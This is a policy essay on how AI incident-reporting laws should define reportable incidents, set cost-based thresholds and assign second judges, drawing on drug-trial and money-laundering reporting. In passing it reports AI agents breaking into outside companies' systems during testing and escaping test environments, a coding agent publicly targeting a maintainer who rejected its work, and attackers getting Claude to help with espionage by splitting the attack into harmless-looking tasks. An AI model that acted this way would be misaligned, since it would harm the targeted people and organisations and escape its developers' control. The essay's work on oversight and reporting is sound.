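A test's result can depend entirely on what counts as one incident. In late 2025, Anthropic disclosed that state-linked hackers had used Claude for espionage by dividing the attack into tasks that looked harmless. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, 2026) argue that the campaign would not clearly be reportable under the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, because the harm came from many tasks together. Gomez and colleagues treated the campaign as one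 incident, and it qualified for immediate escalation.

Fernández Ashman and colleagues also describe harm that no single faulty system caused. Pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market reacted to one another, and prices rose without explicit agreement between sellers. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, interacting trading systems erased nearly a trillion dollars in market value within minutes. A developer that grouped only its own incidents would not detect such harm.

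The typical mistake is to group incidents too broadly or too narrowly. A description such as "the agent pursued its goal too aggressively" could link hundreds of unrelated incidents. A narrower one, such as "the agent exploited version 4.2 of this package", might separate two attacks by the same model, and a developer that wanted to avoid a report could choose the narrower description.

Grouping also takes time, and staff can miss the connection, as OpenAI's did with the warning signs from May.

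### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues' study is the most direct attempt to try these tests on real cases. They started with 27 possible factors from AI rules, incident databases and other industries' reporting systems. They kept those that mattered to the decision, had a precedent elsewhere and seemed practical, which left eight criteria:

| Criterion | What the assessor decides |
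|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Whether AI was a causal factor, and with what confidence |
| 2. Scope | Whether existing rules exclude the incident, for example because it is military |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Whether it involved help with a weapon of mass destruction, stolen weights or loss of developer control |
| 4. Pattern | Whether it shares a root cause with earlier incidents, in which case the assessor judges them together |
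| 5. Harm | The category of harm, and whether its severity is at least 4 out of 5 |
| 6. Cross-border spread | Whether containing it requires international coordination |
| 7. Irreversibility | Whether permanent damage in one country affects others |
| 8. Near miss | Whether a closely averted incident revealed a failure that affects other systems or countries |

The assessor works through the criteria in order. An incident escalates if it meets the third criterion, or if it is severe enough and spreads across borders. A near miss produces an alert, as does a less severe incident that matters internationally. The assessor discards the rest. Escalation means that countries need to coordinate, and an alert means that they should share information or offer support. Because these outcomes concern international action, a discarded incident might still deserve a report to a national regulator.

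| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-linked hackers used Claude for espionage | Escalate | Met the criterion for immediate escalation |
| Grok users made sexualised images without consent | Escalate | Severe when grouped |
| Researchers got into Moltbook's exposed database | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Severe when grouped |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | Signs of a wider risk, without severe harm |
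| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot | Discard | No confirmed AI involvement |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly did not alert authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI was not part of the causal chain |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-assisted influence campaigns | Escalate | Pattern, cross-border spread and irreversibility |
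| A Russian-linked network planted propaganda in AI training data | Escalate | Pattern, cross-border spread and irreversibility |

Two of the five escalations are less certain than the table suggests. The chatbot case and the Grok images each scored no higher than 3 in any category, one short of the required severity. Both scored 3 in several categories, and the scale had no method for combining scores, but Gomez and colleagues counted the aggregate harm as severe. That seems sensible, but another assessor who followed the scale literally could have reached the opposite result.

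The school shooting shows a drawback of testing for causation first. OpenAI's systems had flagged the user's violent conversations, so the company had a warning even though its model did not cause the attack. A national regulator might well want to know about such a warning.

From these cases, Gomez and colleagues identified four patterns that lead current rules to miss incidents, including these three. The rules require confirmed harm, even when the danger is visible earlier. They treat each incident separately, so they miss harm that accumulates. Some of their thresholds are defined in law but impractical to apply. To use the EU's fundamental-rights test, a developer would have to identify every relevant obligation, decide what would infringe it, and then find signs of an infringement in its own data.

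The fourth pattern is the standing condition, a continuing low-level harm across many users with no single event to report. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Counting that as an incident would make it reportable every day. Gomez and colleagues would instead monitor the rate and escalate abnormal changes, which fits a periodic report better than fast notice.

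They conclude that better triggers will not help much without agreed definitions and usable data. Severity scales also do not account for who is affected, even though a chatbot that reinforces delusions is more dangerous to a user with psychosis than to most people.

The study's ten incidents cannot represent every risk. The researchers were the only judges, and they recommend exercises with a wider range of participants. Because the sample consists of notable cases rather than ordinary alerts, it cannot show how often the criteria would raise a false alarm. The study also predates the agent breaches of summer 2026. The Hugging Face breach would probably have been escalated at the third criterion, but only if the assessor accepted that OpenAI had lost control of its agents.

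### The case for a narrow test

A narrow test is easier to apply consistently and leaves regulators time to read what they receive. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, recommends starting with a tightly defined set of harms. It warns that overly broad criteria in other fields have sometimes made useful reports hard to find among irrelevant ones. Reviewing reports is also expensive. The US cybersecurity agency CISA's mandatory reporting system is estimated to cost the agency billions of dollars to run over ten years, although the report projects much larger benefits.

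Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53 as a whole because it deals with demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms and leaves room for experiment. The summer's breaches weaken that argument when it is applied to a narrow incident definition. Agents have now broken into other companies' systems, a demonstrated risk that SB 53 does not clearly cover.

A report on how an agent broke into a system could also help someone repeat the attack, and it may contain trade secrets or the victim's data. Arnold and Llerena favour broader reporting but accept that it needs clear confidentiality rules. These risks are mainly a reason to protect reports and keep the first notice short. A regulator can learn that an agent exploited an unknown flaw without receiving the code it used.

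The California report only partly supports narrow reporting. It also says the criteria should be broad enough to cover unforeseen risks, and it recommends that agencies review submissions frequently and perhaps have the power to widen the criteria. California's data-breach law developed this way, as lawmakers amended it several times to cover more kinds of information when new threats appeared. SB 53 adopted only the report's recommendation to start with narrow criteria.

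The report also suggests that a state could exempt developers from some mandatory reporting if they tested their models sufficiently before release and published a summary. That suggestion looks worse after 2026, because the Hugging Face breach happened during testing of that kind.

### The case for a broad test, and what OpenAI asked for

The Hugging Face breach raised the main argument for a broad test, which is that regulators need a report before they can judge how dangerous an incident was. Arnold and Llerena think a broad definition is reasonable while reports are as short as the state laws allow, and would keep narrow definitions for more demanding disclosures. They would also let developers combine and anonymise some reports, and send only a simple notice while still dealing with an incident. Applying the broad test to periodic reports and a narrower one to expedited reports would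 resolve much of the dispute.

Wiener argues that California could have had a broader law in SB 1047, his vetoed bill, which he told Mission Local had several "pathways" to trigger it. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats changed. Wiener wrote both bills and accepted the narrower definition as part of a compromise, so he is also admitting a weakness in SB 53.

OpenAI's request of August 21 mainly proposes monitoring, though it is often described as a call for stronger incident reporting. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the company wants developers to monitor models for "potential serious incidents" during training and evaluation. OpenAI defines these as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity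 throughout a model's development. The passage quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* requires monitoring but does not add a duty to report the findings.

If California used OpenAI's definition for reporting, the definition would cover the Hugging Face breach, which had just embarrassed OpenAI, without requiring proof of deception or catastrophic risk. The word "could" might also bring in failed attempts. But the definition would miss several other incidents. The takeover of the dormant German wiki might not qualify, because it is unclear whether any confidential information was at stake, and the visa applications almost certainly would not.

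OpenAI may also have commercial reasons for its request. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an expert who thinks large companies could absorb the cost of new safeguards more easily than their competitors. That concern applies much more to continuous monitoring than to a one-page incident report.

### Changes under discussion

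California may soon change its definition. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi et al. (2026) say the state will need to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. A week later, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that include expanding incident reporting and giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown, but it did not specify which incidents to add. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (Newsroom America, 2026).

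The power to shut down a model makes the choice of test more important. An official with that power needs to hear about a dangerous event while a shutdown would still help, and a test that requires casualties would often trigger the report too late.

Even a better definition would apply only to the companies the law covers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for independent reporting for openly available models and AI agents too. It cites a June demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that such models, running locally, could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If someone released a worm like that, there might be no frontier developer with logs to search or a duty to report.

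### Which tests work on the first day

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests three practical considerations for choosing the thresholds that decide which developers a law covers: when the relevant fact becomes known, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. These considerations are just as useful for incidents. The last column below applies each test to the Hugging Face breach as it stood on July 20, when OpenAI connected its agents to the attack.

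| Test | Usable on the first day? | Can outsiders check it? | Hugging Face breach on July 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that has occurred | Sometimes; the victim may know before the developer | Often | Data accessed, but effects on customers unclear |
| Fixed quantity of harm | Seldom, unless the total is plainly very large or small | Usually, in time | Far below California's limits |
| Listed events | Usually, if the terms describe observable actions | Only with access to logs, or from a victim | Reportable if the list includes unauthorised access |
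| Harm that could have followed | Only as a rough judgement | Partly | Probably reportable, but open to argument |
| Change in what is known | Roughly, from a short description | Yes, once they have the description | Reportable as the first known case of its kind |
| Small incidents with the same cause | Seldom | Only with records of earlier incidents | Depended on connecting it to the warning signs from May |

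A list of events is the best basis for the fast clock, provided it describes actions such as entering an outside system without permission. The developer can apply such a test before it knows why the model acted or how much damage resulted. Actual harm should be a separate trigger, because some harm will come from events not on the list.

Potential harm and surprise require more judgement, so they are better for choosing which other incidents to describe in detail in the periodic report. If the same new kind of failure keeps appearing in those descriptions, the regulator can add it to the list. Developers can look for shared causes while preparing the periodic report, but they should file an expedited report as soon as they find that a group of incidents is serious.

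The weakness of a list is that the developer usually holds the evidence. The California report warns that when companies alone decide whether a rule applies to them, many may decide it does not, as happened with an earlier AI rule in New York. Victims provide only a partial check. Hugging Face noticed its intruder, but two of the organisations in Anthropic's cases did not.

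## Setting the line by cost and volume

A developer with a list of reportable events knows what to look for, but on the first day often can't be sure that a listed event has happened. For example, a monitor may have flagged a login to an outside server, which could be a break-in or just a login to the customer's own machine. If developers report every such suspicion within days, the regulator may get thousands of reports a quarter, but if they wait until they are certain, many reports will come too late. Weighing the cost of a report against the harm it might prevent gives a rough idea of how sure a developer should be before reporting.

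### A cut-off from three numbers

Three quantities matter:

- p is the chance that the incident is serious.
- V is the harm, in money, that notice now could avert if the incident is serious, compared with waiting for the next periodic report.
- c is the cost of filing and reading one expedited report.

The cost is the same whether or not the incident turns out to be serious. The benefit comes only if it is, so on average it is p × V. An expedited report is worthwhile when:

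**p × V > c, or equivalently p > c ÷ V**

V is the value of early notice, not the total harm. If a regulator could do just as much about an incident three months later, V is zero, however bad the incident was. V also depends on the regulator's powers. The FDA can stop a drug trial by telephone, so early notice is worth a lot to it. California's proposed emergency shutdown power would raise V, and so would the verified shutdown procedures that its governor wants companies to prepare. Either would lower the level of suspicion at which a developer should report.

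### An invented example

Suppose a developer flags 10,000 episodes in a quarter and sorts them into four groups by how likely they are to be serious. An expedited report costs $20,000, and early notice of a serious incident averts $500,000 of harm. All these numbers are invented.

| Episodes | Chance that each is serious | Serious cases expected | Total reports if the developer files down to this group | Serious cases caught | Harm averted minus cost |
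|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 5 | 10 | 5 | $2.3 million |
| 90 | 10% | 9 | 100 | 14 | $5 million |
| 900 | 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 23 | −$8.5 million |
| 9,000 | 0.01% | 0.9 | 10,000 | 23.9 | −$188 million |

The cut-off is $20,000 ÷ $500,000, or 4%, so the developer should file the first two groups. The 1% group contains as many serious cases as the 10% group, but spread over ten times as many episodes. Filing the 1% group would cost another $18 million and avert $4.5 million of harm.

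About 10 of the 24 serious cases would therefore wait for the periodic report. The developer may find them more cheaply by investigating. If it could identify the serious episodes among the 900 with a quick review costing $1,000 each, reviewing them all and reporting the nine serious ones would cost about $1.1 million and avert $4.5 million in harm. Better triage would do more good here than a lower cut-off.

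The answer also depends on how detailed the report is. The $20,000 figure allows for engineers and lawyers. By contrast, Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, cites an official estimate that a US bank needs between half an hour and three hours to report a suspicious transaction. If a short AI incident report cost $500, the cut-off would be 0.1%, and the 1% group would belong on the fast clock too. This supports keeping the first notice short, as the state laws do, but it assumes that someone has time to read a thousand notices.

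### A shorter period allows a higher line

V measures the cost of waiting for the next periodic report, so it falls when that report is due sooner. Suppose preventable harm grows by the same amount with each day of delay, and developers file each periodic report on the last day of the period. The average delay would be about 45 days with quarterly reports and 15 days with monthly ones, so switching from quarterly to monthly would reduce V from $500,000 to about $167,000. The cut-off would rise to 12%, and the 90 episodes in the 10% group would move to periodic reports. The regulator would get 10 expedited reports a quarter instead of 100.

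In practice, a developer needs time to compile the report. If this takes 30 days for both quarterly and monthly reports, the average waits are 75 and 45 days. If V is again $500,000 with quarterly reports, switching to monthly reports reduces it only to $300,000. The cut-off is then 6.7%, so the 10% group stays on the fast clock. A regulator that wants fewer expedited reports should therefore ask for periodic reports that are frequent and filed soon after each period ends.

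Some harm grows unevenly. If a computer worm does most of its damage in two days, a monthly report would be about as useless as a quarterly one. V would stay high, and only a deadline of hours would help.

### When the regulator cannot read everything

The calculation so far assumes that the regulator reads every report promptly. Suppose instead that it can read only 100 a quarter. If the developer files the 1,000 episodes in the top three groups, 23 of which are serious, and the regulator picks 100 at random, it will read about 2.3 serious cases on average. If the developer files only the 100 episodes in the top two groups, the regulator will read all 14 serious cases among them, even though nine fewer were filed.

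This happens only if the reports look alike. A regulator that could rank them by urgency would read the same 100 first. A rule could help by requiring developers to state their estimate of p on each notice, although regulators would have to check that developers weren't understating it.

If the regulator can read only 50 reports, the developer's best option is to file the ten most likely episodes and 40 from the 10% group, which catches nine serious cases. Reporting each of the other 50 episodes in the 10% group would have cost $20,000 and been worth $50,000 in averted harm. The regulator should therefore treat a higher line as a temporary measure while it hires more staff.

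Hiring may be difficult. According to Gailmard and colleagues, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed, had a budget of $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year, while Amazon alone had invested $4 billion in Anthropic. If reading takes half of the invented $20,000, a thousand reports from one developer would use up that budget in a quarter. State governments often have even fewer technical staff. The workload is also likely to grow. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues expect AI incidents to become more frequent and more consequential. They also say the triage of incident information is one of the early design choices that will shape California's approach for years.

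Gailmard and colleagues warn that broad or ambiguous reporting duties can discourage participation or flood a system with poor data. They would start by requiring reports of narrowly defined, severe events and leave milder ones to voluntary reporting. The cost rule also supports limiting fast notice to a narrow set of events, but it assumes that everything below the line appears in the next periodic report. If that report is voluntary, the regulator may never learn of a missed case. That makes V larger, so the line should be lower.

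### Too many reports from cancer trials

The best measurement of over-reporting comes from the FDA's cancer office. Jarow, Casak and colleagues (2016), in *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative*, examined 160 randomly selected expedited reports from 2015 and found that only 22, or 14%, were informative. From 2006 to 2014, the office received an average of 17,686 expedited reports a year, about 340 a week.

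Most of the uninformative reports did not belong on the fast clock. Mezher (2016) reports in *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say* that 54% of the sample described reactions already listed on the product's label or in the investigator's brochure. Only 38 of the 160 passed all three tests for an expedited report. Of those, 16 described anticipated events, which patients with the disease often have anyway, leaving the 22 informative reports. Because the sample is small, the true share of informative reports could plausibly be from 9% to 20%. Cancer patients have many serious medical events, so other kinds of trial may produce fewer uninformative reports.

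A figure of 14% does not by itself prove that companies report too much. In the invented example, the best policy also yields 14 serious cases from 100 reports, and catching those cases justifies filing the other 86. The 54% figure is stronger evidence, because a company can see before filing that a single case of a reaction already in the brochure will probably add little. It could have left those reports out at almost no risk.

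The FDA had already tried to fix this. In September 2010 it issued a rule that revised the definitions and clarified when to report. The rule also required companies to analyse events together when a single case could not show whether the drug was responsible. Senior officials predicted better reports and fewer uninterpretable ones. Yet Jarow and colleagues found a slight increase in the number of expedited reports per drug application each year after the rule, even though the FDA had published one guidance document and drafted another in the meantime.

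After the review, the FDA kept urging companies to send fewer reports. Jarow complained that companies "pull the fire alarm" too often, according to Pink Sheet's *Industry Needs To Submit Fewer Safety Reports, US FDA Official Says*. Oncology Practice Management's *FDA perspective on safety reporting of serious adverse events* describes the agency's plan, after a successful pilot, to receive the reports in a digital format that would make uninformative ones easier to identify. Experts at a meeting on electronic portals for these reports thought the quality of the reports mattered most, though better software can help with sorting, according to CTTI's *Safety Reporting Meeting Summary* (2021).

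Mezher lists three causes that the FDA reviewers identified: reporting rules that differ between countries, fear of liability, and unclear thresholds for combining cases. AI developers could face all three. A company that answers to regulators in the EU, California, New York and Illinois may find it simplest to send them all whatever the strictest one asks for.

Fear also affects the staff who make the decisions. Thompson, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Walking the tightrope of justifiable decision‑making*, held four focus groups with 23 people who work on British academic drug trials. Participants wanted to report in proportion to the risk but worried that someone would later judge their decisions inadequate. The paper also cites American research, based on two surveys and 20 interviews, which found that the FDA's rule had reduced the work little or not at all, largely because companies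 feared the consequences of misjudging causation. These studies suggest that a clearer definition will not cut the number of reports much if people can get into trouble only for not filing.

Since April 28, 2026, British trial teams have sent reports of serious unexpected reactions only to the medicines regulator, and no longer to a research ethics committee as well. The focus groups took place before this simplification, so they can't show whether it worked.

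### How fines change what companies report

Takáts explains over-reporting with a model of banks and money laundering. A bank studies a transaction and sees either strong or weak signs of laundering, but its short report can't convey everything it knows. The government mostly sees only whether the bank filed. It fines the bank if it successfully prosecutes a transaction that the bank did not report, but never for an unnecessary report. In simplified form, the bank files when:

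**p × q × F > the bank's cost of filing**

Here p is the chance that the transaction is laundering, q is the chance that the government finds out without a report, and F is the fine. This resembles the cost rule, except that the bank considers its own expected fine instead of the harm to the public. If the fine is high enough, the bank reports even transactions with weak signs of laundering.

Suppose 1% of transactions are laundering and the bank reads the signs correctly 90% of the time. If it reports only transactions with strong signs, about 8% of its reports identify laundering. If it reports everything, which Takáts calls "crying wolf", the share falls to 1%, the same as if the government picked transactions at random.

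The same calculation works for AI. Suppose filing costs a developer $10,000, half of the invented $20,000 total. The fines below are the maximums in New York and Illinois for first and later violations.

| Fine for a serious incident left unreported | Chance that the regulator finds out | Developer's own cut-off | Reports in the invented quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 5% | 20% | 10 |
| $1 million | 50% | 2% | 100 |
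| $3 million | 50% | 0.7% | 1,000 |

The same $1 million fine produces too few reports when discovery is unlikely and the right number when it is fairly likely. At that higher likelihood, tripling the fine produces ten times as many reports. In the EU, where the maximum fine is at least €15 million, the pressure to file could be even stronger. But real developers would also weigh the bad publicity or lawsuits that could follow a report, which would push their cut-off for filing back up.

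American data fit Takáts's model. Fines for failing to report, imposed by the Treasury's financial crime agency, rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. But the attacks of September 2001 changed law enforcement in many ways, so the data don't show that the extra reports caused the decline. *Know your red flags* (Meinzer, 2025) describes a sharp rise in reports after record fines on large financial institutions, which gave the authorities more to read.

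Italian evidence points the other way. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks the authorities had inspected in 2012 and 2013 with banks they had not. Inspected banks later filed more reports, mainly when the inspection led to action such as a reprimand or a request for a fine. Both high-quality and low-quality reports increased.

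These findings may be compatible. Italian inspectors who find an unreported suspicious transaction ask the bank to explain why it did not file. That gives the bank a reason to improve its judgement, whereas a higher fine can make it file whatever it is unsure about. Gara and colleagues could not separate the effects of different kinds of action, so their study does not show that large fines are harmless. They also cite a comparison in which reports became more informative in the Netherlands, where supervisors relied on education, but only more numerous in the United States, which used harsh sanctions.

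Takáts suggests lower fines, a fee for each report, or temporary protection from fines for banks with good reporting records. A fee makes little sense for AI while regulators still struggle to hear about incidents at all. Protection from fines looks more suitable. For example, a regulator could promise not to fine a developer that put a doubtful case in its periodic report and gave its reasons, even if the case turned out to need fast notice. Staff would then have a safe alternative to filing everything quickly.

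### Too few reports from doctors

Drug regulators also miss most adverse reactions. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that searched intensively for drug reactions and checked how many had reached the official reporting systems. In the median study, 94% had not been reported. The median was still 85% in studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs.

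Later work shows that reporting rates differ widely between places. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin dies and peels away. Only 4% were reported to the national monitoring programme. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives* describes a survey in which 38% of 132 health professionals said they had not always reported reactions they suspected. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier review that found a strong link between under-reporting and professionals' knowledge and attitudes.

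Over-reporting and under-reporting can happen at the same time because different people do the reporting. A busy doctor gains little from filling in a form and often faces no penalty for skipping it, while a company running a trial has a legal duty to report, a compliance department and a fear of lawsuits. The FDA can therefore get thousands of useless reports from companies while health authorities never hear about most reactions in ordinary care, and counting reports would not reveal either problem.

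AI developers have legal reporting duties like those of drug companies, but so far their reporting record looks more like that of doctors. Most of the known agent incidents of 2026 came out through victims, journalists, outside researchers or voluntary disclosure, and developers had missed several for months. A higher fine for failing to file would do little about incidents developers have not found, unless it also made them search harder. The Italian results suggest that inspections might do more.

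Under-reporting also makes the cost rule less useful, because the rule applies only to flagged episodes and a developer that wants fewer reports can flag less. If a developer's monitor missed half of the serious incidents, the developer could follow the 4% cut-off exactly and still leave the regulator badly informed.

### Rare catastrophes and guessed probabilities

V is an average, so a few disasters can dominate it. Suppose that in most serious incidents early notice averts $500,000 of harm, but one in a thousand is a catastrophe in which it averts $1 billion. V is then about $1.5 million and the cut-off is 1.3%, so the developer still files only 100 reports. If two in a thousand are catastrophes, V is about $2.5 million, the cut-off is 0.8%, and the developer must file 1,000 reports, but nobody has the data to tell these two rates apart.

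A regulator can reduce this problem by setting different cut-offs for different kinds of incident. An error in a web form might have a V close to zero, while a possible theft of model weights might have a V of $50 million. The cut-off for the theft would then be 0.04%, so almost any credible suspicion would be enough to justify fast notice. This is a good argument for a short list of events that developers must always report quickly, and for the EU Code's practice of starting the clock when the developer reasonably suspects that its model was involved.

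The probability p is also a guess, and the developer makes it. A developer that would rather not report can estimate 3% where an outsider would say 6%. An auditor can test this by fully investigating a random sample of the episodes the developer did not file. If the true rate were 4%, a sample of 100 would have less than a 2% chance of containing no serious cases. Finding none is therefore good evidence that the group belongs below the 4% line, though it can't show whether the rate is 1% or 0.3%.

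Sampling works much worse for the rarest events. If the true rate is 0.1%, an auditor who investigates 100 episodes will find nothing about 90% of the time, and if it is 0.01%, about 99% of the time. The difference between these rates hardly matters for ordinary incidents, because both are far below the 4% cut-off. But for a possible theft of weights, where the cut-off is 0.04%, a developer should report if the rate is 0.1% and wait if it is 0.01%.

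## Who classifies an incident, and when the clock starts

At present, the developer usually decides alone how likely an incident is to be serious. It also knows when it first saw the evidence, so it largely controls when its own deadline begins. Drug trials limit this control by letting a second party classify the event and, in the most serious cases, by starting the clock before the company has reached a conclusion.

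### The either-party rule

Under the trial regulations in eCFR, an event is serious if it has one of the listed outcomes "in the view of either the investigator or sponsor". If the trial doctor thinks a patient's collapse put her at immediate risk of death, the event is life-threatening even if the company disagrees. The company can also classify an event as serious when the doctor thought it was minor.

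The rule covers how serious an event is, but not what caused it. In the United States, the sponsor decides whether there is enough evidence to suspect that the drug caused the event. *New FDA Regulation to Improve Safety Reporting in Clinical Trials* (2011) explains that one doctor can rarely attribute an isolated event to a drug and often lacks timely access to data from other patients. Before the new FDA regulation, investigators reported only the events they considered probably drug-related. They must now report every serious event so that the sponsor can look for patterns.

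European rules give the trial doctor, or investigator, more say about the cause. Under *Annex III Safety Reporting* of the EU's trial regulation, the sponsor may not downgrade the investigator's assessment of causation. If the sponsor disagrees, it must file both opinions. If the investigator has not given an opinion, the sponsor must ask for one.

A second reviewer catches more serious cases but also raises more false alarms. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 doubtful cases are serious, and that each reviewer recognises 80% of the serious ones and wrongly calls 5% of the others serious. Suppose also that the two reviewers' mistakes are independent.

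| Rule | Serious episodes caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 16 | 49 |
| Either reviewer can call an episode serious | About 19 | About 96 |
| Both reviewers must agree | About 13 | 2 |

The either-party rule cuts missed cases from four to about one, but it almost doubles false alarms. If both reviewers read the same misleading transcript and make the same mistakes, the second reviewer catches no additional cases.

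### How often assessors disagree

The most detailed figures come from a stroke trial with 4,011 patients in 23 countries. *Central adjudication of serious adverse events did not affect trial's safety results* (Godolphin, Montgomery and colleagues, 2018) compared the judgements of local investigators with those of independent adjudicators who did not know which treatment each patient had received. The investigators reported 1,473 serious adverse events, and the adjudicators removed only 29 (2%) from that category. But the adjudicators reviewed only events that investigators had already called serious, so the study doesn't measure how often investigators missed a serious event, the mistake an either-party rule is meant to correct.

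They disagreed much more about cause. On a five-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely" related to treatment, they gave the same answer for 56% of events. The weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for answers close together on the scale, was 0.31. Investigators thought the treatment was at least possibly responsible for 116 events and adjudicators for 121, but only 45 events appeared on both lists. An either-party rule on cause would have covered 192 events, about two-thirds more than the investigators' list alone.

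These disagreements did not change the trial's conclusions about safety, and Godolphin and colleagues suggest that trials of well-understood treatments may not need a second review. This argument is weaker for AI agents, because their typical failures are still poorly understood.

Two other studies compared investigators with sponsors directly. Kopetskie and Chin, in *Site Investigator vs. Sponsor SAE Causality*, looked at more than 1,400 serious events in 76 studies supported by Rho, a company that helps run trials. Investigators attributed 22% of the events to a study treatment or procedure and sponsors attributed 33%, so they must have disagreed about at least 11% of events. The sponsors' higher figure is perhaps surprising, but Kopetskie and Chin warn that Rho's studies may not be typical.

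Applied Clinical Trials' *Interexpert Agreement on Adverse Events’ Evaluation* describes a smaller study of 50 serious events in lung cancer trials. Sponsors and investigators agreed about the cause of 96% of them. Four drug-safety experts then judged the same events without seeing either opinion, and all four agreed on only 32%. Twenty of the events were in patients who received a placebo with their chemotherapy. Investigators still blamed the study drug for four of these, while the experts individually blamed it for one, four, five and fourteen.

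Sponsors usually receive the investigator's opinion along with the case, so the 96% may partly reflect deference. A second judge for AI incidents should therefore form an opinion before reading the developer's.

Assessors can also disagree about seriousness when the harm is moderate. Poppy, Ziniel and Hyman (2022), in *Variability in Serious Safety Event Classification among Children’s Hospitals*, sent seven deliberately difficult cases to hospital quality leaders. Among those who thought staff had departed from accepted practice, at least 83% called four of the cases serious, but only 57% to 69% called the other three serious. In the most divisive case, a pump failed while giving adrenaline to a fragile patient after heart surgery. The patient's blood pressure dropped, but they recovered fully. The hospitals split 57% to 42% on whether this was serious, with one unsure.

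A written severity scale can help reviewers agree on how serious an event is. In *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients*, two expert teams using an explicit five-level scale agreed almost perfectly on severity (kappa 0.85) but barely agreed on cause (kappa 0.19). A new scale helped only a little in *Prospective assessment of inter-rater reliability of a neonatal adverse event severity scale*, where pairs of observers gave the same grade to 56% of newborns' adverse events without the scale and 63% with it.

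For AI incidents, a second judge would be most useful for deciding whether a listed event happened and how much harm it did. Assessors would probably disagree more about why the model acted as it did, which the full investigation can address later.

### Who could be the second judge for AI?

| Second judge | What they can see | What they have at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Business using the model | Effects on its own systems and customers | It may share the blame, and it relies on the developer's service |
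| Outside evaluator | Its own tests and any transcripts the developer shares | It needs the developer's cooperation for future work |
| Injured party | The harm, and sometimes logs of the attack | It may want compensation, or may want to keep a breach quiet |
| Auditor | The developer's records and staff, usually months later | The developer often pays the fee |
| Independent panel | Whatever evidence others send it | Little, if its members have no ties to the industry |
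| Regulator | Reports from several developers and any records it can demand | Critics may blame it for missing a danger or for overreacting |

The business using the model is the closest equivalent to a trial doctor, because it can see what happened after the model acted. EU rules for high-risk systems already require a business that identifies a serious incident to promptly tell the system's provider, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025). If the business can't reach the provider, it is expected to cooperate with the authorities. An either-party rule would go further by requiring the provider to file a report whenever the business classified the incident as serious.

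In most of the known agent incidents of 2026, however, the developer was testing its own models, so no customer could act as second judge. The owner of the affected system is then the best candidate. In the RubyGems dispute, researchers alleged an attack. If the registry's operator had agreed with them, an either-party rule could have required OpenAI to report the incident with both accounts attached, much as European drug sponsors must. A regulator could then have asked both sides for their logs.

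Only some complainants should have this power. Trial sponsors deal with a limited number of qualified investigators. The Office of Sponsor and Regulatory Oversight, which oversees trials at the US National Cancer Institute, accepts assessments only from licensed physicians named on the trial's federal form. An AI rule could limit the power to identified organisations that supply the time of the incident, the system affected and some evidence. The developer would triage other complaints as usual. This limit would exclude most individual users, so the regulator should also accept reports from them directly.

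Auditors and panels are better at checking decisions afterwards. The stroke trial's adjudicators finished 88% of their reviews within 24 hours, but 9% took at least 90 days because the adjudicators needed more information. Arnold and Llerena would have auditors find out how hard the test environment was to escape, whether there had been earlier warning signs, and whether any harm was continuing.

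The regulator can overrule the developer only on incidents it knows about. In California's approach, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, companies disclose information and government bodies verify it. Verification requires the power to demand records. The FDA has this power in drug trials, where a sponsor must supply, within 15 days of a request, any additional data the agency considers necessary. But the state AI laws require little more than a short description.

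### Incentives to report, delay or look away

Whoever classifies an incident may worry that the report will later appear in a lawsuit. The European Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and act legal compares this assurance to the EU's data-breach rules, under which a report does not automatically lead to sanctions. Under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, notifying the authorities likewise does not by itself increase a company's liability.

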